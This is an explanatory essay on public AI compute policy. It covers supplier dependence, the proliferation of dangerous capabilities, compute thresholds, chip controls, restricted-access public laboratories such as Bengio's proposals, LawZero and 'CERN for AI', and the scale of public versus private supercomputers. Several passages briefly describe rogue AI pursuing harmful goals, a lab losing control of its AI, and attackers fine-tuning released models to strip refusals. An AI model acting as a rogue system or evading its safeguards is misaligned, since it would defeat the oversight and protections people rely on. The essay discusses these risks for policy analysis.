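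Critics also want environmental limits. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's electricity in 2023. Davies and Vipra would require suppliers to report their equipment's lifetime emissions, and would give priority or lower prices to users who run efficient workloads. Such rules reduce the energy each project uses but do not cap the total. Fieke Jansen and Michelle Thorne, also writing for AI Now, want environmental justice at the core of industrial policy and doubt that large-scale AI is compatible with Europe's climate goals. How much a public machine adds to emissions depends on whether its users would otherwise have rented a private one.

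### Whether early dependence has to last

Defenders of public compute can accept much of this and reply that governments must start with the suppliers that exist. Davies and Vipra think most countries have almost no chance of making their own advanced chips in the short to medium term. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommends that Europe begin mostly with proprietary technology and gradually move to a more autonomous system. The European Commission has begun in much this way, signing letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its AI gigafactories, planned facilities several times the size of Europe's strongest AI factory, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

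The reply that governments will depend on large firms only "at first" gives no end date. Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026) already report in *EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* that dependence on Nvidia could undermine the project's strategic goals. To test the reply, governments would need to publish figures showing whether their dependence is falling.

A programme's reliance on its largest supplier is better measured by that supplier's share of spending than by total payments. If a programme spends $90 million of its $100 million budget with one company, and five years later spends $150 million of $300 million with it, its reliance on the company has fallen from 90% to 50%. The share could still mislead if the programme's software worked properly only on that company's chips. Experience at Edinburgh's supercomputing centre suggests that software locks a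 facility in for longer than hardware does. A better test would be to move a sample of users' programs to a rival's chips and measure the time and performance lost. The US Department of Energy's emphasis on portable software let it change hardware smoothly over several generations, which is the best evidence here that a public buyer can stay free to switch. But most governments lack the department's national laboratories and decades of experience.

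Saari and Wu's argument suggests also measuring the share of models trained on public machines that later run on the three big clouds. Knowing who rents space in new data centres would help too, since SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites a McKinsey projection that Big Tech will account for 65% of European demand by 2028.

Which figure matters depends on the goal. A European facility that replaced half its Nvidia chips with AMD's would have more bargaining power with both companies, but it would depend on American suppliers as much as before.

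## The case that wider access spreads dangerous capabilities

AI Now and its allies fear that public compute will fail to loosen the large firms' hold on AI. Many people in AI safety worry more about what happens if it succeeds, and far more organisations can build the most capable models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities could help a small group cause mass harm, for example by engineering a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, and defences may not keep up.
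2. Compute is a bottleneck, so people who cannot get much of it cannot train a model with these capabilities.
3. Every additional holder of a dangerous capability adds a chance of misuse, accident or theft.
4. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

If all four hold, a government can make a catastrophe more likely by handing out enough compute or releasing a capable enough model. The first and third premises apply to both policies. The second concerns public compute, which removes the bottleneck for whoever receives it. The fourth concerns only released models, because the operator of a public machine can close a user's account, though it cannot get back a model the user has already trained and copied. Concluding that governments should do neither also requires thinking that the added risk outweighs the benefits, and most safety advocates think so only above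 some level of capability.

The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. If every holder has the same independent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − chance per holder)^(number of holders)

If each holder has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, three holders create a 3% chance of disaster that year, and a hundred create a 63% chance. But if vetting cuts each holder's chance to 0.01%, the total for a hundred is about 1%, less than for three unvetted holders. The figures are invented, but they show why safety advocates object much more to giving everybody access than to giving it to a few hundred known researchers.

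### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, not careful policy, and that a technology cannot be un-invented.

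His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would discover it independently. Governments could also try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. Before long, a few people would start destroying cities.

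This follows from three features of the present world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a secret plan. Countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

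The more damage one use of a technology can do, the less easy it has to be to count as a black ball. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they could build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. This is one reason AI safety writers talk so much about biology. It might be enough for a model to make a biological weapon moderately easy for a small team to produce, rather than easy for everybody.

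Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take and, for some technologies, one is enough. Screening is more useful while a technology still needs specialised equipment, because few people can use it. He suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A public supercomputer that checks its users resembles those companies, whereas releasing a model's weights is more like giving everybody a DNA-making machine.

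Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. His general remedies are much stronger global governance and policing intensive enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack, and he deliberately says very little about their drawbacks. He illustrates the policing with a society in which everybody wears a camera and microphone around the neck. A government that wanted to avoid such measures would have good reason to keep a black ball out of circulation. But the hypothesis covers technology in general, so anyone applying it to a particular AI model still has to show that the model is dangerous enough to count as a black ball.

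### Why defenders might fall behind

Publishing software usually helps defenders, because volunteers find flaws in the code, somebody fixes them, and users install the fix. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and most AI. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve, for four reasons.

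Attackers can fine-tune a released model to remove its refusals or add dangerous abilities. They can also study the weights for weaknesses that are hard to find from outside. Research on those weaknesses is slow and expensive, and it often produces no straightforward fix because a model has no faulty line of code to rewrite. Even a good fix may not reach the many products that others have built on the model, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old version.

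Even when a released model is hard to make safe, society may be able to defend itself against what the model helps people do, depending on the field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.) A new pathogen can spread long before anyone develops a treatment. Water and power systems sometimes run for years or decades on software that nobody has updated, because operators cannot switch them off or the supplier has gone out of business. The paper acknowledges that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

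In cybersecurity, wide access to good models might help well-staffed defenders find their own flaws first, but do little for a small water company that cannot install the fixes. Defenders have far fewer options in biology, so the case for restricting access is stronger for a model that can guide pathogen design than for one that can find software flaws.

Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to create the most extreme risks. That judgement is now three years old and predates the safeguards against biological misuse that several developers added in 2025. Seger and colleagues also said that some highly capable models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but that release might become safe once society had better defences.

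Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, take a similar middle position for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They propose tiers of openness, in which developers release more only as they show that it is safe. They doubt that licences can prevent misuse, pointing to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. They also note that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapted a publicly funded model could therefore make it less safe without intending to.

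### How efficiency gains spread capabilities

Even if no developer ever released its weights, capabilities would still spread because training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and to better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. They combine the two in a simple model:

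performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to (money spent × operations bought per dollar)

Both kinds of improvement raise the performance that a given budget can buy. More people can then afford any particular level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone, including those with the largest budgets, can get higher performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and smaller ones later.

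Suppose a dangerous capability takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP today, and better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold every year. Then:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

After about 2.1 years, 3^t is about 10, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is enough. After 4.2 years, 10^24 FLOP is enough. The table shows what three developers could achieve if each kept its compute constant. Each figure is the number of FLOP a run would have needed at the start to get the same result.

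| Developer and actual size of run | At the start | After 2.1 years | After 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| Public facility user, 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| University group, 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

The company has the dangerous capability from the start, the public facility's user gets it after 2.1 years, and the university group gets it after 4.2. By then the company can train a model that would have needed a hundred times as much compute at the start. Pilz and colleagues think the company could use this lead to protect others, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a poison somebody designed with a worse one.

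The same arithmetic gives a way to measure how much public compute speeds up the spread of a capability:

years gained = log(increase in a user's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

A facility that gives the university group ten times its usual compute brings the capability forward by about 2.1 years, and one that gives it three times as much brings it forward by one year. These figures are upper limits on the facility's effect, because a user who could have rented the same machines commercially would get the capability no sooner. Releasing a model's weights removes the wait for everyone, including people who could never have trained the model themselves.

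Pilz and colleagues argue that governments can use the waiting period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users to screen DNA orders, tighten controls on laboratory equipment or pay the leading developers to build defensive tools. They recommend that developers give model weights only to responsible researchers in the meantime. The waiting period also matters for accidents. If a leading company found that a model was impossible to control, it could decide not to use it, but falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build a similar one.

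Some of the model's simplifying assumptions make capabilities appear to spread faster than they do. It assumes that everybody benefits equally from better algorithms, but companies increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The model also holds budgets constant, whereas the largest developers have raised theirs quickly, which widens their lead without delaying smaller developers. The lead can also disappear on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost nothing. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, defenders cannot count on having much better models than attackers.

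The second premise also fails for some specialised tools. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. One accelerator performing 10^15 useful operations a second could do AlphaFold's training in a little over a day. Pilz and colleagues think most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, but biological tools like AlphaFold could help with weapons, and limiting access to supercomputers would do little to stop people training such tools.

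### Why compute thresholds may stop working

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, as did a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Edward Kembery calls the thinking behind such rules the "Big Compute" paradigm. It appeals to regulators for three reasons. Few organisations can afford very large training runs, so there are few to watch. The size of a run gives an early hint of what the model will be able to do. And because chips and data centres are physical, officials can find them and restrict access to them.

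Kembery argues that each of these advantages weakens as models shrink. In the example above, a rule covering runs of at least 10^26 FLOP would catch the company's first dangerous model but, 2.1 years later, would miss an equally capable model that took 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but after 4.2 years they would have to supervise every run of 10^24 FLOP, including the university group's, most of them probably harmless. Kembery adds that nobody has made clear what evidence or procedure should guide such changes.

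The threefold rate is roughly in line with research Kembery cites, which found that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, about a 2.7-fold gain each year. The estimate ranges from 5.3 to 13 months, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take anywhere from about a year and a half to more than three and a half years. Kembery also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that includes cheaper hardware. It implies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, somebody could match the best models of 2024 in 2029 for the price of a family car.

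Kembery treats such projections cautiously because progress may hit unknown limits, but he also describes how it could speed up. If the most advanced models become good at AI research, they may discover more efficient algorithms, and spending at the frontier would then make dangerous models cheaper for everyone else.

Cheaper training would make thresholds less useful, but it would also weaken the case against public compute. While a dangerous capability requires an enormous machine, a threshold can catch it, and a public machine of that size is a serious concern. Once the capability costs only a few thousand dollars to train, the threshold fails, but misusers no longer need a public machine. Public compute therefore adds most to the spread of any one capability in the years between, when training is too expensive for most misusers but affordable for a government programme. The length of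 that period depends on the size of public machines, most of which are much smaller than those of the leading companies.

### Whether governments can control chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states for as long as possible. They call this nonproliferation, and they also aim to deter rival powers from trying to dominate through AI and to stay competitive. Nonproliferation has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights and research from theft or deliberate leaks. AI security means building safeguards into services the public uses and checking the identity of people, such as virologists, who need fewer restrictions.

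Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name the buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there. Governments would also supervise the disposal of old chips. To justify these controls, the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that developers use and their models' results on standard tests. That correlation describes past models, and is a weaker guide to what a small group will be able to do later with better algorithms.

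They propose an international agreement that nobody should release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think public release may be much more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to use biological weapons. They do not try to protect companies' secrets from the most capable states, because they think doing so is implausible and would damage research.

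Little of this rules out public compute. A public data centre has a known address, a list of its chips and staff who can refuse a user. Eric Schmidt, whose commission promoted the US National AI Research Resource, co-wrote the paper. The paper suggests giving every citizen a digital key to a share of the country's compute, which they could use or lease to others, so that people would keep some economic power if AI took over their work. This would let more people use chips without giving them physical possession. It would still need rules about who could lease the shares, since someone planning misuse could otherwise collect them.

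One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that compute is general-purpose. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a government can restrict it without affecting many people. The accelerators used to train a dangerous model can also be used to forecast the weather, analyse medical scans and run ordinary chatbots. Bostrom argues that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when too many parts of the economy need them. Another difference follows from the work of Pilz and colleagues. The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, so a pile of chips that is too small to be dangerous now may not be too small in a few years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. A thief also has to move uranium, whereas someone with a stolen password can use a data centre from another country.

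Hendrycks and colleagues reply that chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, because people design them. A manufacturer can update a chip's built-in software so that the chip reports its location, refuses to join an unauthorised cluster, or stops working unless an approved authority renews its permission. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres, so governments would not have to track every laptop. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such controls would be imperfect and temporary, and want to use the time gained to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

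The reply is persuasive about smuggling, as long as dangerous models need many advanced chips, but weaker against misuse by people with legitimate access. A chip can measure its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country it is in but not what its user is doing. Only the facility's operator can find that out, by checking the user and the project. The controls would also affect law-abiding users. If chips needed regular permission from their American suppliers to keep working, a European public data centre that used them would depend on those suppliers, and on the US government, for as long as it ran.

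## Proposals for public AI with restricted access

The operator of a public data centre can vet its users and close their accounts. Some people who fear both concentrated control of AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities want public AI to rely on these safeguards. They propose that a public body pay for advanced models and decide what they are for, while keeping control of the weights.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

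Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, worries in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that some obvious safety rules would create a new danger. If governments license only a few developers and restrict open distribution of the most powerful models, misuse becomes harder, but whoever runs those few laboratories could gain enough power to threaten democracy.

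He also doubts that rules alone would be enough. Some countries will have weak ones, criminals will ignore them, and companies or armies racing a competitor may skimp on safety. So he wants a "Plan B" of research on defensive AI that could protect people from a rogue system, meaning a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. The defensive AI has to be at least as capable as the rogue one, so somebody has to build very capable AI.

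Bengio proposes that non-profit laboratories in several democracies develop AI. Governments would pay most of the cost, but the laboratories would be independent of them, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool the laboratories' computing power. He rejects giving the work to companies because investors would push them to expand. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses, so a company would be tempted to build one that can.

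He wants several laboratories in case one loses control of its AI or its host country stops being a democracy. If the laboratories have been sharing their progress, the others will have systems of similar strength. This protection disappears if one laboratory gets far ahead and keeps its discoveries to itself.

Sharing also gives thieves more targets, and a theft from one laboratory could expose what all of them know. Each site in the network therefore needs better security than a single laboratory would need for the same overall risk.

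Bengio would keep the defensive methods confidential, because attackers who read about them could design around them. He would also withhold any discovery that made AI more capable. The laboratories would share safe applications, such as those in medicine, with universities and companies, and probably some safety methods with every country.

### What Bengio has built since

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it started with $30 million, and its backers included the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Bengio wants to use it as a guardrail that judges what other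 AI systems are about to do.

He thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it watches, which means training it on a similar scale. Although LawZero grew out of a case for confidentiality, it planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for the larger version.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C as partners. LawZero is still a single laboratory, and the network of equals that was supposed to keep any one member in check does not exist.

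In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. He wants the world to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European governments share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for quite different projects. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 when she announced investment in AI gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*).

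Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two leaders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, think the Commission's projects fall well short of the name. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* reports that they want a publicly governed research centre backed by a treaty, like CERN.

The Centre for Future Generations has a more detailed plan that avoids a treaty because negotiating one would take too long. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money. The EU's supercomputing programme has this form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. *Building CERN for AI* estimates a cost of €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Funding would have to continue after that because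 the AI chips are expected to last about four years.

The institution would be publicly controlled, with a central site and further computing hubs in member countries. Its founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU states. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the research, but in-house teams would do sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, under tighter security. Countries with partial membership could join only the less sensitive projects.

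Petropoulos and colleagues would release models in three stages as the models became more dangerous:

1. The institution publishes the weights, so that small firms can build on them.
2. When a model is too risky to publish, approved companies receive the weights under licence and pay towards the research. They sell services based on the model.
3. When a model poses extreme security risks, the institution keeps the weights and runs the model itself for customers.

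This lets the institution be open while openness carries little risk. But the second stage favours companies with money to contribute, which may be the large firms that public AI is supposed to challenge. It also puts copies of the weights on several companies' machines, so they are only as secure as the least secure licensee. The third stage is safer and could also be fairer, because a small firm can buy a few hours of a hosted service without paying for a research programme.

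On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative. It is a non-profit laboratory for research that is too expensive for universities and too far from the market for many investors. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the seven states are considering reserving 100 million GPU hours a year for it on public machines, equal to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. A consortium of the states would own the laboratory.

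| Plan | Who controls the machines | Who may hold the weights | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network, 2023 | The laboratories, perhaps with a shared pool | The laboratories, if they keep advances in capability confidential | Safe applications and some safety methods |
| CERN for AI, 2025 design | A publicly controlled institution, with private data-centre partners | Anyone at first, then licensed companies, then only the institution | Most research, safety assessments and parts of internal audits |
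| European Future AI Initiative, 2026 | Mainly the states, which would reserve time on public machines | Undecided | Undecided, though the founders favour open science |

The original CERN is a poor guide to the last two columns. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Physicists could easily accept these terms because knowledge of the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone build a weapon. An AI laboratory that expected its models to become dangerous would have to give up part of the openness that made CERN attractive to so many countries.

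### Giving researchers models as well as machines

Public bodies can also provide restricted access to AI models without building a frontier laboratory. In 2022, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a post by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane for the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested that the planned US National AI Research Resource offer access to existing models as well as computing time. Researchers would send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another on a different machine. Either the public resource or the model's developer would host the model.

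Researchers save money by studying an existing model instead of training their own. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training Gopher, a large language model that DeepMind built in 2021, at about $9.2 million. They compare this with a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3, which probably used fewer than 10,000 short prompts. Each prompt and its answer came to about 40 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the study used at most 400,000 tokens, which cost $24 at $0.06 per thousand.

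They rounded this up to $100 and calculated that $9.5 million, roughly the price of one Gopher, would pay for five such studies by every AI doctoral student in the United States. For many groups the comparison is:

raw compute: number of groups × cost of a training run

hosted model: cost of hosting + number of groups × cost of using the model

If a hundred groups each trained a model like Gopher, they would spend $920 million in total. If they each spent $100 on a hosted model instead, the total would be $10,000 plus the cost of hosting. No research programme would pay the larger sum, so groups with only raw compute would study much smaller models. The cost difference has probably grown since 2022, because leading models now cost far more to develop, although reasoning models also cost more to use.

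Giving groups access to a hosted model instead of raw compute also changes the proliferation risk. A group with enough compute to train a capable model would hold the weights, and could publish them or have them stolen. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, so adding groups doesn't increase the number of people who hold the weights. The host can also watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user. Anderljung and colleagues would give researchers easy access to most models and ask them to apply for those with high potential for misuse.

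Users can still extract some of a model's capability by distillation. The host also has to decide whether to allow fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards. A platform that held many companies' models would be an obvious target for thieves, which is one reason to let developers host their own models.

Some research still needs raw compute. A group studying how training data affects a model may have to train one from scratch. In later comments on the US resource, GovAI proposed extra review for larger grants of compute. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues suggested a similar system for Britain in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, and wanted compute providers to verify their customers' identities.

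Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading companies to offer their models through the platform would be the hardest part. They suggested paying developers and creating an expectation that anyone who trained a model with public compute would offer it there. This expectation would be a useful alternative to requiring open weights, because other researchers could examine the model and the public would get something for its money without a permanent release. Companies now sell API access to most leading models, so a public platform would have to offer more than ordinary customers get. Anderljung and colleagues mention fine-tuning and remote study of a model's inner workings.

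### Public compute and safety in California and Britain

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* is a law that provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and also places duties on frontier AI developers. The cluster is meant to advance safe and equitable AI and support research that benefits the public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law also protects employees who report certain risks.

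The two parts have advanced at different speeds. The developers' duties do not depend on the cluster, but the consortium cannot start until the legislature funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said no money had been approved. The consortium's plan is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed the deadline but no report.

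If CalCompute goes ahead, the law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own staff, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The University of California would run it if possible. The consortium would decide who could use the machines and on what terms, so CalCompute could be either restricted or fairly open.

In November 2023 the British government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, priority use of the country's public AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and studies their risks.

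This kind of priority lets government safety researchers go ahead of others in the queue. Reserving a fixed number of hours would protect safety work better if demand from companies grew. Outside the institute, safety research competes with other goals. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists the government programme's four criteria for computing time: strategic relevance to Britain, potential to grow, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. A safety project could meet all four, but none gives it an advantage over a commercial project.

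Whittlestone and colleagues urged Britain to also give academics API access to frontier models through the same resource. They argued that if the government wanted universities to scrutinise private developers, letting them study the developers' models was more direct than giving them chips.

### Whether restricted laboratories would serve the state

A laboratory that keeps its models from the public may end up working mainly for the government that pays for it. Bengio himself wrote that governments might use advances in AI to dominate other countries or their own political opponents. He therefore proposed that democracies negotiate the funding together, so that none could set the terms alone.

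Canada promised LawZero C$150 million and Germany promised it €100 million, or a little over C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Either government could therefore remove about half the public money by withdrawing. LawZero says its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A non-profit has no shareholders, but it can still depend on its largest donors.

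At the announcement, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart spoke of technological sovereignty. These remarks suggest that national advantage helped win the money, an aim Bengio wanted to keep out of the laboratories' work. They are not evidence of interference, since ministers usually justify spending by its benefits at home.

Defensive research is also hard to separate from military research. A system that can find and disable a rogue AI on a computer network might help a government break into a rival's network. Bengio expects his laboratories to work closely with national security agencies to put their methods to use. The ban on military dominance should therefore be enforced by someone outside those agencies who has access to the secret work.

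Petropoulos and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to political influence. They would fill the board with political representatives of the member countries, because they think a board that looked neutral would invite hidden influence. The board would choose the director and approve major releases, and leave daily decisions to the staff. Votes would depend partly on how much each country had paid, and no outside body would formally oversee the board. Citizens could at least identify the minister responsible, though few would choose a government based on this issue.

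The objection is weaker when a laboratory offers a service to the public. A restricted model could still run a cheap public assistant, and a hospital could use the model without holding its weights. The hosted service in Petropoulos and colleagues' plan comes close to this. Bengio's laboratories would instead have a single defensive mission and pass useful applications to others, so the public would mostly have to trust that the laboratories were protecting them.

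### Whether outsiders could check the work

Secrecy makes that trust harder to earn. Scientists normally find mistakes by reading each other's papers and repeating the experiments, and Bengio would keep much of the research out of the usual academic channels. The laboratories could check one another, but they would share methods and so might share errors. If they all used the same flawed test for deception, they could all approve the same dangerous system.

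Petropoulos and colleagues would make secrecy the exception. If staff hid information without a clear security reason, their programme could be shut down. The institution would protect whistleblowers and disclose the capabilities of its models, including those still in training. An expert board would audit its work and publish part of the results. The board's independence is the weak point, since the politicians it advises would appoint its first members, and later members would propose their own successors for the politicians to approve.

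With hosted access, outsiders such as universities could test a public laboratory's model directly for bias or dangerous knowledge and publish their findings without holding the weights. But the laboratory would control which experiments were possible and could see its critics' requests. An independent body would therefore have to decide who got access, and some researchers would need to examine the weights on the laboratory's premises.

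LawZero has also tried to support its claims with a formal safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the case was for a system that would judge and block other models. A laboratory can publish a safety case without releasing the model's weights, so outsiders can look for errors in the reasoning. They would still need to test the trained system to find out whether it behaves as the argument assumes.

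## How far public machines are from frontier scale

In 2019, the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, which belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025, it was Colossus in Memphis, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had more than 50 times Summit's computing power. People who hope for a public competitor to the large firms and people who fear what its users might build both tend to assume that public machines can train something close to a frontier model. That assumption was fair in 2019 but is now harder to defend.

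### The falling public share

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on public records of about 500 AI supercomputers that existed between 2019 and early 2025. It includes only machines that had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when they opened. Companies owned less than 40% of these machines' total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed public-private ventures owned the rest.

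The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to a cycle in which investment paid for bigger machines, the machines produced better AI systems, and the systems attracted users and more investment. Public research budgets have no such cycle. The US National Science Foundation is spending over $400 million on the facility that houses its new flagship computer, while Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware.

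The true public share is probably below 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. If it included every public machine and missed only private ones, the public share would be 15% of that 10 to 20%, or 1.5 to 3%. The true share is presumably between 1.5 and 15%, because some governments, especially China's, also don't disclose all their machines. These figures measure ownership, but a government can also rent private machines for its researchers.

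The gap between the largest public and private machines has widened since March 2025. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, was then the largest known public AI supercomputer, with 22% of the power of Colossus. It now has only about 4% of the power of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If growth had continued at the rates seen up to 2025, El Capitan would still have about 12% of the power of the largest site. But the largest sites have grown faster than before, and the US government has not yet opened a machine larger than El Capitan.

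### The machines side by side

Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be a useful comparison, so machines are usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, the number format most common in AI training. The chips in JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI are from the same generation as the H100 and count as roughly one each. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation counts as about 2.5.

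| Machine | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,000 | 29.7 | 4% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,500 | 15.8 | 2.1% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,400 | 7.1 | 0.9% |
| Horizon, University of Texas | 10,000 | 15–20 for the whole data centre | 0.9% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,000 | about 3.5 | 0.5% |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 820,000 | 1,037 | 75% |
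| Prometheus (Meta) | 1,000,000 | below 824 | 91% |
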